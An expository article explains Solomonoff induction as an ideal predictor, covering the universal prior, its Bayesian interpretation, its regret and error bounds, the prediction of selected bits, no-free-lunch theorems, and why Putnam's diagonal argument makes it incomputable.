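# Solomonoff induction as an ideal predictor, and what it takes to learn about the world

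## What is Solomonoff induction?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting the next item in a stream of data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and averages the programs' predictions using those weights. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in the 1960s as a general theory of induction, or reasoning from past observations to future ones. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but theorists study it as an ideal because its definition is short and its total error is provably bounded on any data that some program could have generated.

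### The prediction task

A binary sequence arrives one bit at a time. Before each new bit, the predictor must give a probability that the bit will be 0 and a probability that it will be 1. Here x is the string of bits so far, and x0 is that string followed by a 0. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines a predictor as any precise rule that turns a finite string x into a pair of probabilities for the next bit. The predictor takes no actions, makes no queries, and receives no information about what the bits stand for.

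The bits can encode text, thermometer readings or the output of a camera, so this setting is broader than it looks. Solomonoff (1964) held in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* that almost all problems of induction fit the form of extrapolating one very long sequence, which presumably contains all the information relevant to the problem. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that questions such as whether the next raven will be black fit this form directly. Learning a function fits it too. If the sequence consists of the pairs (1, 1), (7, 49) and (−3, 9), followed by a lone 5, a predictor that has learned the squaring pattern will put most of its probability on 25 coming next.

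A predictor needs some starting view about which sequences are likely. The standard way to update that view is Bayes' rule. The predictor gives each hypothesis in a set a prior probability, multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Bayes' rule does not supply the priors, and *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) describes finding them as the conceptually harder part of the problem.

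A predictor that treats all sequences of the same length as equally likely cannot learn, because it gives the next bit probability one half whatever came before. Treating them as equally likely also conflicts with how people judge evidence. A fair coin produces one hundred 1s in a row with probability 2^(−100), about 10^(−30), the same as for any other particular sequence of a hundred bits. Yet anyone who saw the hundred 1s would suspect a simple process behind them. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, make the same point by asking whether anyone would believe that a sequence alternating 0101… without a break came from coin flips. Laplace noticed the puzzle around 1800, but he had no general definition of a regular sequence. The theory of computation later provided one, under which a sequence is regular to the extent that a short program can print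 it.

### Programs as hypotheses

In Solomonoff's scheme, a hypothesis is a program. "Print 01 forever" is the hypothesis that the sequence alternates between 0 and 1. A program that simulates the solar system and prints the position of Mars each night is a hypothesis about astronomy.

The theory runs its programs on a universal machine, which can run any program written for any other computer once it has a translator. An ordinary programming language with unlimited memory would do. Solomonoff (1986), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a convenient version with three tapes. The machine reads its program from an input tape and writes to an output tape, moving in only one direction on each, and calculates on a third tape where it can move back and forth. Because it can never erase what it has printed, reading further input can only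 extend the output. Computer scientists call such a device a monotone machine.

Each program of n bits receives the weight 2^(−n), the probability that n fair coin flips spell out exactly that program. There are 2^n binary strings of n bits, so if every string counted as a program, the strings of each length would have a total weight of one, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount that Solomonoff's first report on the theory worked around this with an extra factor that shrinks as strings grow longer.

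The cleaner fix is to allow only self-delimiting programs, meaning programs whose end the machine can recognise without an end-of-file marker. One simple way to make a string self-delimiting is to write every bit twice and finish with 01, so that 101 becomes 11001101. The machine reads the bits in pairs and stops at the first pair whose bits differ. This code roughly doubles the length of the string, and much more compact ones exist. The important property, which all these codes share, is that no valid program is the beginning of another.

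That property keeps the total weight at or below one, a result known as Kraft's inequality. Among all endless sequences of coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, a fraction 2^(−n) begin with a given n-bit program. If no program is the beginning of another, no sequence can begin with two different programs, so the fractions add up to at most one. For instance, the programs 0, 10 and 110 have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which sum to 7/8. The remaining 1/8 is the fraction of sequences that start with 111.

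The same machinery gives a measure of how complicated a single string is. The description length of a string x, or its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x and stops. A million 1s in a row have a very small description length because the program needs only a loop and the number one million, which takes about twenty bits to write. A million coin flips will almost certainly have a description length close to or above a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. Fewer than one such string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

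### The Solomonoff prior

Now let the universal machine read random coin flips as its input. Most random inputs produce nothing of interest, but some of them happen to be programs that print the data. The Solomonoff prior, M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. As a sum it is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. A small condition prevents double counting, which Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), spells out: p counts only if the output would no longer begin with x after removal of p's last bit. Without it, a ten-bit program and all of its longer extensions would enter the sum separately, although they cover the same coin flips.

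Prediction is then a ratio. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is 0 is

M(x0) / M(x).

In terms of coin flips, this is the share of inputs that print a 0 next, among all those that reproduce the data so far.

The sum keeps every program that gets all of the data right, however long or contrived, and permanently drops any program that gets even one bit wrong. Hutter and colleagues connect this with two old maxims: Epicurus' advice to keep every explanation consistent with the observations, and Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest. M follows both by keeping every consistent program and giving shorter ones more weight. The short programs tend to contribute most of the total. If the shortest program whose output begins with x has 1,000 bits, then M(x) is at least 2^(−1000) and, by an inequality that Gács and Vitányi give, at most about 2^(−980). The infinitely many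 longer programs together therefore raise the probability by a factor of at most about 2^20.

The probabilities for 0 and for 1 add up to slightly less than one. Some programs print x and then halt, or calculate forever without printing another bit, so their weight counts towards M(x) but towards neither M(x0) nor M(x1). Mathematicians call an assignment of probabilities that can fall short of one in this way a semimeasure. Solomonoff preferred to divide by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x), so that the two predictions add up to exactly one. According to Gács and Vitányi, he had a long technical argument about this with the mathematicians Leonid Levin and Robert Solovay.

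### Why this is Bayesian updating

The coin-flip definition of M doesn't use hypotheses with prior probabilities, so M's connection to Bayes' rule may not be obvious. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) give a short proof of the exact connection in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*.

Every program for a universal machine has two parts. The first is a self-delimiting code that picks out some particular machine Tᵢ from a list of all monotone machines, and the second is whatever input Tᵢ goes on to read. The length of the whole program is the sum of the two lengths, so its weight is the product of two weights, and the sum that defines M(x) splits accordingly. Let cᵢ be the length of the code for Tᵢ, and let Pᵢ(x) be the probability that Tᵢ prints an output beginning with x when it reads coin flips. Then

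M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−cᵢ) × Pᵢ(x).

Each machine Tᵢ is a hypothesis, and its term is its prior probability, 2^(−cᵢ), times the probability it assigns to the data. A machine is a deterministic hypothesis if it ignores its coin flips and a probabilistic one if it uses them. A machine can also mix the two, for example by printing the digits of π in the even places of the sequence and coin flips in the odd places.

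From here the updating rule follows in two steps. After the data x, the share of the total that belongs to hypothesis i is

wᵢ(x) = 2^(−cᵢ) × Pᵢ(x) / M(x),

which is its posterior probability, the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to it in the light of the data. And because Pᵢ(x0) equals Pᵢ(x) times the probability Pᵢ(0|x) that the hypothesis gives to a 0 after x, the prediction ratio becomes

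M(x0) / M(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × Pᵢ(0|x).

The predictor averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. When the next bit arrives, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the bit, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1.

Wood and colleagues also proved the converse. If a mixture gives positive weight to every one of these hypotheses, and a program can approximate the weights from below, then some universal machine has a Solomonoff prior equal to that mixture on every string except the empty one. Choosing a universal machine is therefore equivalent to choosing a set of such weights.

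### A worked example

The full sum has infinitely many terms, but three are enough to show how it behaves. Suppose the data so far are 01010101 and there are only three hypotheses: "repeat 01", with a 5-bit program; "fair coin", with a 3-bit program; and "01010101 and then all ones", with a 14-bit program. These lengths are invented for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Prior weight | Probability given to 01010101 | Prior × probability | Relative weight | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
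|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 5 | 2^(−5) | 1 | 2^(−5) | 512 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 3 | 2^(−3) | 2^(−8) | 2^(−11) | 8 | 1/2 |
| 01010101 and then all ones | 14 | 2^(−14) | 1 | 2^(−14) | 1 | 0 |

The relative weights add up to 521. "Repeat 01" contributes all of its 512 to the prediction of a 0, the fair coin contributes half of its 8, and the third hypothesis contributes nothing. The next bit is therefore 0 with probability 516/521, or about 0.99.

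The fair coin started out ahead. Before any data its weight was four times that of "repeat 01", because its program is two bits shorter. But it gives only probability one half to each bit that arrives, so its weight halves every time, and after two bits the two hypotheses were level. (In the coin-flip picture, the 3-bit program is an instruction to copy the rest of the input to the output. To print 01010101 the machine must then read those same eight bits as input, which makes 11 bits in all and gives the same weight of 2^(−11).)

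The third hypothesis fits the eight bits as perfectly as "repeat 01" does, but it predicts a different ninth bit. Only program length separates the two. The program for "repeat 01" is nine bits shorter, which makes it 2^9 = 512 times as probable. Any method of induction has to deal with hypotheses like the third, because infinitely many of them fit any finite body of data. Solomonoff's method includes them but gives them less weight the longer their programs are.

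Now suppose the ninth bit is a 1. The weight of "repeat 01" falls to zero and stays there. The fair coin leads "all ones" by four to one, and the probability of another 1 is 3/5. If the 1s keep coming, each one halves the fair coin's weight. The two surviving hypotheses are level after the eleventh bit, and after the twelfth "all ones" leads by two to one, although its 14-bit program looked very implausible after the eighth.

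### Changing the machine

All these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine as well as on the string. A program that takes 5 bits in one language might take 500 in another, but the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can change the lengths.

Take two universal machines, U and V. Because U is universal, there is a translator r, a fixed string of bits that makes U behave like V: when U reads r followed by any program for V, it prints what V would have printed. Now let p be the shortest program for x on V. Then r followed by p is a program for x on U, perhaps not the shortest one, and so

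K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |r|.

The same argument works in the other direction with a translator from U to V. The two description lengths of any string x therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator, which does not depend on x. Similarly, the prior M_U(x) is at least 2^(−|r|) times M_V(x), because putting r in front of each program lengthens it by |r| bits.

How much this helps depends on the amount of data. A 10,000-bit translator hardly matters for a string whose description length is ten million bits, but it could outweigh everything else in the eight-bit example above. Sterkenburg also warns that someone who fixes the string first and then picks the machine can make the difference as large as they like.

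### Origins

In his January 1971 dissertation, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, Levin called the invariance theorem the "central result that prompted all further investigations". He credited it to his supervisor, the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, and independently to Solomonoff, who had started from a different place.

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he attended courses by Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted to derive probabilities from logic alone. In the summer of 1956, Solomonoff was one of about ten participants in the Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to Gács and Vitányi, John McCarthy, one of the organisers, suggested there that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff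 offered a counterexample, the problem of predicting how a sequence continues from its start. McCarthy wondered whether, if a machine had printed the start, whatever it printed next would be a reasonable guess. They did not pursue the idea that summer, but it is close to the theory Solomonoff later developed.

He set out that theory in a technical report in November 1960 and then in a two-part paper in 1964. In the abstract of the first part, he concedes that "few rigorous results are presented", and the early formulas involved sums that did not converge. Levin made the theory rigorous by using monotone machines and semimeasures, in a 1970 survey with Alexander Zvonkin and in his 1971 dissertation. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) still uses Levin's framework, defining the prior through a universal monotone machine and its minimal programs.

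Kolmogorov, who was interested in information and randomness, arrived at the idea of description length in 1963–64 and published it in 1965. He learned of Solomonoff's work afterwards and began citing it in 1968, when other people started to notice it. Gregory Chaitin was the third to reach the definition independently, in a 1969 paper. Description length is now usually named after Kolmogorov, even though Solomonoff had the idea first. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, calls it a "side product" of Solomonoff's work on induction.

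## In what sense is it an optimal predictor?

Solomonoff induction is optimal in the sense that, on any sequence, its total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence runs. That number is about the length of the shortest program for the other predictor. The proof takes a few lines, and it also yields a limit on the number of wrong guesses and, when a computable process generates the data, convergence to the right probabilities.

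### From dominance to regret

Take a source μ, a process that gives a probability μ(x) to every finite sequence x, and suppose that a program can compute those probabilities. Write K(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest such program. The source is then one of the hypotheses that M averages, with a prior weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). No term of that weighted sum is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as the single term for μ:

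M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x).

Theorists call this property dominance. M gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it, and the fraction stays the same as the sequence grows. (Strictly, the right-hand side carries one more constant factor, which depends on the universal machine but not on x or μ.)

Turning this into a statement about predictions takes a way of scoring them. The log loss of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/1024 costs ten. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, and logarithms turn products into sums. M's total log loss on x is therefore −log₂ M(x), and the total for a predictor that uses μ's own probabilities is −log₂ μ(x). Taking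 minus the logarithm of both sides of the dominance inequality gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The gap between the two totals is M's regret relative to μ. It is at most about K(μ) bits on any sequence of any length. Sterkenburg proves the same result for any Bayesian mixture, with minus the logarithm of the hypothesis's prior weight in place of K(μ).

The three hypotheses in the earlier example illustrate the bound. Together they gave the string 01010101 a probability of 521/2^14, which is a total log loss of 4.97 bits (if the rest of the prior weight belongs to programs that print nothing). "Repeat 01" had no log loss on those eight bits and has a 5-bit program, so the mixture's regret was very close to the maximum of 5 bits. The fair coin's log loss was 8 bits, about three more than the mixture's. On longer data, the regret per prediction becomes negligible. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits,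 then over a million predictions M's log loss is on average at most a thousandth of a bit more per prediction than μ's.

### How many errors does it make?

The simplest case is a deterministic source, which gives probability 1 to a single infinite sequence. The source has no log loss on that sequence, so M's total log loss there is at most about K(μ) bits. Suppose we always guess the bit that M gives the higher probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, M gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit of log loss. The number of wrong guesses is therefore at most about K(μ). If the shortest program for the binary digits of π is 1,000 bits long, this rule will get at most about 1,000 digits wrong in the whole infinite expansion.

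The same count follows from the weights of the programs. Each time M guesses wrongly, the data rule out programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never ruled out, and its weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so the total can halve, and M can guess wrongly, only about K(μ) times.

For a random source, even a perfect predictor will often guess wrongly, and the useful comparison is between M's probabilities and the true ones. Solomonoff proved the central theorem in 1978, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, restate it. At each step, take the difference between M's probability for a 0 and the source's, and square it. The expected sum of these squares over the whole infinite sequence is at most about

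(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) ≈ 0.347 × K(μ).

The proof has three steps:

1. Average the regret over the sequences that μ generates. It was at most K(μ) on every sequence, so its average is too.
2. Split the average regret into one term for each prediction. Each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and M's: the expected extra log loss from using M's probabilities when μ's are correct. It is never negative.
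3. Apply Pinsker's inequality, by which a divergence in bits is at least 2/ln 2 times the squared difference in probability. For example, predicting 0.6 for a fair coin costs 0.0294 extra bits on average, and the inequality guarantees at least 0.0289.

For a source with K(μ) = 1,000 bits, the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of such predictions is at most about 34,700. Over a billion predictions, that is at most about one in 29,000. With probability one, the sum over infinitely many predictions is finite, so the errors shrink towards zero.

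*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that these totals don't show when the errors will come. A short program can print zeros for 10^100 steps and then switch to ones, and M will almost certainly be wrong at the switch. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives a bound for each step of a computable sequence. M's probability for the wrong bit at step n is at most about 2^(2k − K(n)), where k is the length of the shortest program for the sequence and K(n) is the description length of n. Most numbers near a million take about twenty bits or more to describe, so the bound is small at most of those steps if the sequence is simple. A round number like 10^100 has a much shorter description than most numbers of its size, so M gives a correspondingly higher probability to a change at exactly that step.

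### Reliability and optimality

Sterkenburg distinguishes two guarantees in these results, reliability and optimality. M is reliable because its probabilities converge to the true ones, with probability one, whenever a computable source generates the data. M is optimal because, for any computable predictor, M's total log loss exceeds that predictor's by at most a constant, whatever the data.

Reliability and optimality both follow from dominance, but μ has a different role in each. For reliability, μ is the process in the world that produced the sequence, while for optimality it is only a rival predictor. Any computable predictor can serve as μ, because multiplying its successive predictions gives a probability for each finite sequence. The regret bound then holds for that predictor on every x, with no assumption about where x came from.

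So reliability needs an assumption about the world, whereas the assumption behind optimality is about methods of prediction. The statistician Mark Schervish, whom Sterkenburg quotes, remarked that as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

M can be optimal in this sense and still do worse than another predictor on some sequences. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives the simplest case, a predictor that always predicts 0 with certainty. It has no loss on an endless run of zeros, while M has some, but its loss becomes infinite as soon as a 1 appears. In general, a specialized predictor can beat M on its own sequence by only about the length of its program.

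On short data, the fixed number can be too large for the bound to be useful. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the bound is uninformative for the first thousand predictions, because a predictor that always gives probability one half loses only 1,000 bits over that stretch. M's regret relative to that predictor is also small, so M never does much worse than blind guessing. The lengths also depend on the universal machine, and Young notes that a bad enough choice of machine makes the bounds arbitrarily loose.

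Convergence holds with probability one, but it can fail on particular sequences. For example, a fair coin could come up 0 forever. On that sequence, M's probability for another 0 approaches 1, although the true probability remains one half at every toss. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the coin has probability zero of producing that sequence.

Sterkenburg explains that M can fail to converge on a sequence even when some computable predictor converges on it, and that any two versions of M built on different universal machines disagree indefinitely on some sequence. The regret bound allows such failures. A predictor whose errors shrink like 1/n converges, but its total loss still grows without limit. M can match that total to within a constant and still keep making large, increasingly rare errors, if its loss is slightly lower elsewhere.

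### Does it work in an uncomputable universe?

M's hypotheses are all programs, and a common defence of this restriction is that M predicts nearly as well as any computable method on whatever data arrive. The defence does not assume that the universe is computable. Even if some physical process is uncomputable, people and their machines presumably have to predict it by computable methods. On this view, the hypotheses are ways of reasoning about the world and need not be complete models of it.

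Suppose a box prints, one bit at a time, the correct answer to whether each program in a numbered list ever halts. No computable predictor gets all of these bits right, and M can't predict them all either. But the printed answers are part of the data. If other events depend on answers already printed, a short program can look them up and predict those events, and M's total loss will be close to that program's.

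Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will succeed, but argued that it will succeed if any method does. His version concerned long-run frequencies and convinced few people. The regret bound is a much stronger result of the same type, since it covers every computable method and every sequence.

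The guarantee is relative to computable predictors, so in a universe where they all do badly, M may too. The defence of M as optimal also assumes that every usable prediction method is computable. If brains or instruments could use an uncomputable process directly, the bound would not cover their predictions unless the outputs of that process also appeared in M's data in time for M to use them.

Sterkenburg instead points out that M was compared only with computable predictors because those are the ones anyone could use, yet M itself is not computable. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor could have M's guarantee. Reichenbach defended a method that people could follow. The regret bound shows that M, an ideal that nobody can follow, would be nearly as good as any method that people can use. This claim about the ideal holds even in an uncomputable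 universe, but it is a weaker kind of justification than Reichenbach wanted.

A more technical difficulty is that the bound limits only total loss. For example, two boxes might take turns printing bits, with the second always repeating the bit the first has just printed. A sensible predictor gives probability one half to each of the first box's bits and probability 1 to each of the second's. Its total log loss after n pairs is n bits, so M's total is at most about n bits plus a constant. But if M happens to lose slightly less than one bit on some of the first box's outputs, it can lose the difference on the second's without breaking the bound, so the bound alone doesn't show that M learns the copying rule.

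### Predicting only some of the bits

Whether M learns such rules was an open problem for years. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied this problem in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, using the same pattern, in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it and the odd bits can be anything. They remark that any child would quickly learn to predict the even bits. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't apply, because the sequence as a whole may not come from a computable source.

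The problem matters for classification, where a learner sees an item and must predict its label. A simple rule may identify the letter in an image even if no simple process generates the images. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of sorting video files into colour and black-and-white films. A short program could sort them, but a program that generates realistic films might have to be enormously long, and the standard bound grows with the combined length of the two programs.

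Lattimore and colleagues found that the answer depends on whether the predictor uses M's probabilities as they stand or rescales them to add up to one, as Solomonoff preferred. This choice had seemed unimportant. The rescaled version learns every computable pattern of this kind. If a program that always halts decides at each step whether to predict the next bit and which bit to predict, and its predictions are always right, then the rescaled probability of the correct bit tends to 1 over the steps where the program makes a prediction.

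The proof bounds the total weight of the programs that print the data so far and then break the pattern. A machine with the pattern built in can stop each such program at the first violation, which makes the program self-delimiting. All the self-delimiting programs for a string x have a combined weight of only about 2^(−K(x)). As the sequence grows, the ratio of this weight to M(x) tends to zero, by a theorem that four other mathematicians had communicated privately.

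Without the rescaling, M can fail even on bits that always repeat the one before. Lattimore and colleagues built a sequence by repeatedly choosing the continuation to which M gives less weight. Each choice rules out programs that would have kept printing, until most of the remaining weight belongs to programs that never print another bit. They then doubled every bit of the sequence and showed that M's probability for the repeated bit stays clearly below 1 at infinitely many steps. M assigns the missing probability to no further bit being printed. The repeated bit still becomes far more probable than the other bit, so a person who always guessed the more probable bit would eventually guess every repeated bit correctly.

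#### How fast does it learn them?

The 2011 theorem gave no rate of convergence. The 2011 paper suggested that the errors on the selected bits might add up to no more than about the description length of the pattern, as they do when the whole sequence is computable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov have shown that this is false. Even for repeated bits, and even with the rescaling, the summed error probabilities grow without limit on some sequences. The growth is very slow. At infinitely many lengths N, the sum is at least a constant times log N / log log N.

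They also proved that if each error is raised to any fixed power greater than 1, the sum is finite for every pattern that an always-halting program can check. Similarly, the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but the sum of the squares of its terms stays below 2. The sum can be finite only if the errors approach zero, so the result also gives a new proof of convergence for these patterns. This is welcome because Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version of the private theorem that the 2011 proof relies on.

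The bound on this finite sum is very large. For squared errors, it is a constant times k^4 × 2^(2k), where k is the length of the program that checks the pattern. At k = 100, k^4 × 2^(2k) is above 10^68, while the bound on the squared errors for a source with a 100-bit program is about 35. Nobody knows whether a bound that grows only like a power of k is possible in general. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved one for classification, provided the k-bit labelling program runs within a fixed computable time limit.

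They illustrate the slow growth with the question of whether the sun will always rise. If each sunrise is written as a 0, then after a long enough run of zeros, M gives a probability close to 1 to the hypothesis that the zeros will go on forever. But if the sunrises are interleaved with the outputs of an unexplained black box, then for some outputs M's daily probability of a sunrise still tends to 1, while the product of those probabilities over the whole future is zero. This amounts to predicting that the sun will eventually fail to rise. Such black-box sequences are uncomputable, and every computable source has probability zero of producing one, so this weakness matters more against an adversary than with ordinary data.

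#### Two ways to restore the bound

One remedy is to use a variant called online algorithmic probability, in which the programs receive the black box's outputs, or the images to classify, as inputs and predict only the labels. A shorter description of the inputs then can't offset an error on a label. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that, whatever the inputs are, the summed errors are at most about k ln 2 for a k-bit labelling rule, or 69 for a 100-bit rule. This works only if we know in advance which bits are inputs and which to predict.

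*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) offers the other remedy, which uses a hypothesis that follows the known pattern on the selected bits and copies M's own probabilities on the rest. This hypothesis and M have the same loss on the bits where it copies M, so any regret comes from the selected bits, and the usual bound would apply to those. The ordinary mixture contains no such hypothesis, because no program can compute M's probabilities.

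Kusum adds it by giving the programs access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can themselves consult the device. The oracle may answer at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. The resulting predictor can appear inside its own hypotheses. Its total log loss on the selected bits of a deterministic pattern is at most about the pattern's description length, plus a constant.

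The same argument covers patterns that hold only with some probability, such as even bits that repeat the previous bit nine times out of ten. Kusum proves that, with probability one, the oracle predictor's probabilities for such bits converge to the right ones. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether ordinary Solomonoff induction, after rescaling, also does this, and the question remains open.

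### Why no-free-lunch theorems don't contradict the bounds

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any general-purpose learner. Lattimore and Hutter state a version for classification. If every possible assignment of labels to items is equally likely, then every algorithm mislabels the same expected share of the items it hasn't seen, whatever its training data. With two possible labels, the share is one half. This is because, under this assumption, the labels of some items carry no information about the labels of others.

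The equivalent assumption for sequences is that all sequences of a given length are equally likely, as with coin flips. Under this assumption, no predictor can learn. This is consistent with the regret bound, which only compares M with other predictors on the same sequence. On a typical run of coin flips, the best computable predictor does hardly better than guessing, so M can match it and still be wrong half the time.

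The uniform average also hides M's advantage on sequences with strong patterns, because almost all strings are patternless and the patterned ones barely affect the average. On a million coin flips, M loses at most a few bits more than a predictor that always gives probability one half. On a million 1s, M loses only a few bits in total, while the other predictor loses a million.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the uniform average is relevant to the world. Lattimore and Hutter note that under it, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption absurd for real situations, and see Solomonoff induction as evidence that general learning is possible given only that the environment has some structure. Sterkenburg concludes more cautiously that every learning method anyone can run still has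 restrictive assumptions built in, and succeeds only where they fit. The bounds are compatible with both views, since they guarantee that M will exploit any pattern that some short program can exploit, but don't explain why the world should contain such patterns.

Replacing the uniform average with the Solomonoff prior gives a free lunch, but Lattimore and Hutter could prove only a small one. If classification problems follow the rescaled prior, and the learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of items, then for large enough problems some algorithm has an expected error below one half. They call this result "extremely weak". Their setting is harder than sequence prediction because the learner gets no feedback after training. A limit on the total number of errors therefore helps little, since they could all fall on the unlabelled items.

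## Why can no computer carry it out, and what is such an ideal worth?

To predict with M, a computer would need the value of M(x), the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with x. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the obvious way to approximate it, which is to run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x) over time.

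The difficulty is knowing when to stop running the programs. At any moment, some have printed x, some have printed a bit that conflicts with x, and the rest are undecided because they have printed only part of x. If the programs that have printed x weigh 0.03 in total and the undecided ones weigh 0.01, then M(x) is between 0.03 and 0.04. Some of the undecided programs may print the rest of x after another trillion steps, while others will run forever without printing anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can identify all the programs that never finish, so the computer can't discard them to close the gap between the two bounds.

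Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument, published a year before Solomonoff's main paper, rules out any cleverer method that would find M(x) without running the programs.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam criticized Carnap's search for a formal rule of induction. He required that any such rule eventually detect every computable pattern and that it be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could use it. He then proved that no rule can meet both requirements. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof.

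Take any computable predictor, and build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, run the predictor on the bits so far and look at its probability for a 1. If that is below one half, write a 1. Otherwise write a 0. A program can carry out these instructions, because the predictor is computable, so the resulting sequence has a computable pattern. Yet the predictor never gives more than probability one half to the bit that actually comes. It loses at least one bit of log loss at every step, or at least a million bits over a million steps, while the program that generates the sequence would predict it with no loss at all. (If a program can only approximate the predictor's probabilities, it may be unable to detect an exact tie. A close approximation is good enough, since it still keeps the probability of the actual bit below, say, 0.51.)

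Laplace's rule of succession, which belongs to the family of rules that Carnap studied, illustrates the construction. After n bits of which k were 1s, the rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. Before any data this is 1/2, so the construction writes a 0. The probability of a 1 is now 1/3, so it writes a 1. The probability returns to 1/2, so it writes another 0. The resulting sequence, 010101…, defeats Laplace's rule, which can never detect the alternation because it uses only the counts of 0s and 1s.

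A predictor that recognizes more patterns would predict this sequence, but it would have a diagonal sequence of its own. The program for that sequence is only slightly longer than the program for the predictor. Shane Legg later developed this fact into a theorem about how complex a powerful predictor must be.

Suppose M were computable. Then some program of k bits would compute its diagonal sequence. M gives the first t bits of that sequence a probability of at most 2^(−t) by construction, but at least about 2^(−k) by dominance, however large t is. These bounds contradict each other once t is well above k, so M is not computable, and neither is any other predictor with M's guarantee.

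#### Do scientists escape the argument?

Putnam thought ordinary scientific method could do what Carnap's rules could not. Scientists accept a hypothesis that someone has proposed, keep it until the data refute it, and then adopt another. This procedure will settle on any true computable hypothesis if someone eventually proposes it.

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, builds on an objection that Kelly, Juhl and Glymour made in 1994. Putnam's procedure depends on an outside supply of hypotheses, and no program can list every computable pattern and nothing else. If scientists may draw on such a supply, a Bayesian may too, and will then do equally well. Without that supply, Putnam's procedure is another fixed method with its own diagonal sequence. Sterkenburg concludes that either science cannot discover some computable patterns or science is itself uncomputable, and he finds both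 options dubious.

Carnap responded by giving up the demand that a rule find every computable pattern. He imagined a true hypothesis that at every moment has some simpler rival that also fits the data. A scientist who prefers simplicity would never accept the true hypothesis, and Carnap saw nothing unreasonable in that. Solomonoff kept the demand and gave up the requirement that the rule be computable.

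### Levin's way round, and where it fails

Levin's version of the theory gives up only as much computability as it must, using a technique that has a precedent in the theory of programs.

Suppose a program could list, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, every function on the whole numbers that is computable for all inputs. The function g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 would then also be computable for all inputs, but it differs from each fᵢ at input i, so no such program can exist. There is no contradiction if the list may include programs that never finish on some inputs. In that case g can be on the list as some fₖ, because fₖ(k) has no value and so neither does g(k). A program can list all programs of this wider kind, and a universal program can run any of them.

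Levin relaxed the definition of a probability in the same way. He allowed semimeasures and required only that a program can approximate each value from below. A program can list all such semimeasures, and their weighted sum, M, dominates every one of them. M also belongs to the class, because a program can approximate it from below too. No ordinary computable probability dominates all the others. Putnam's construction no longer works, because it needs to determine when a probability is below one half, and a program can never determine that from approximations that only rise.

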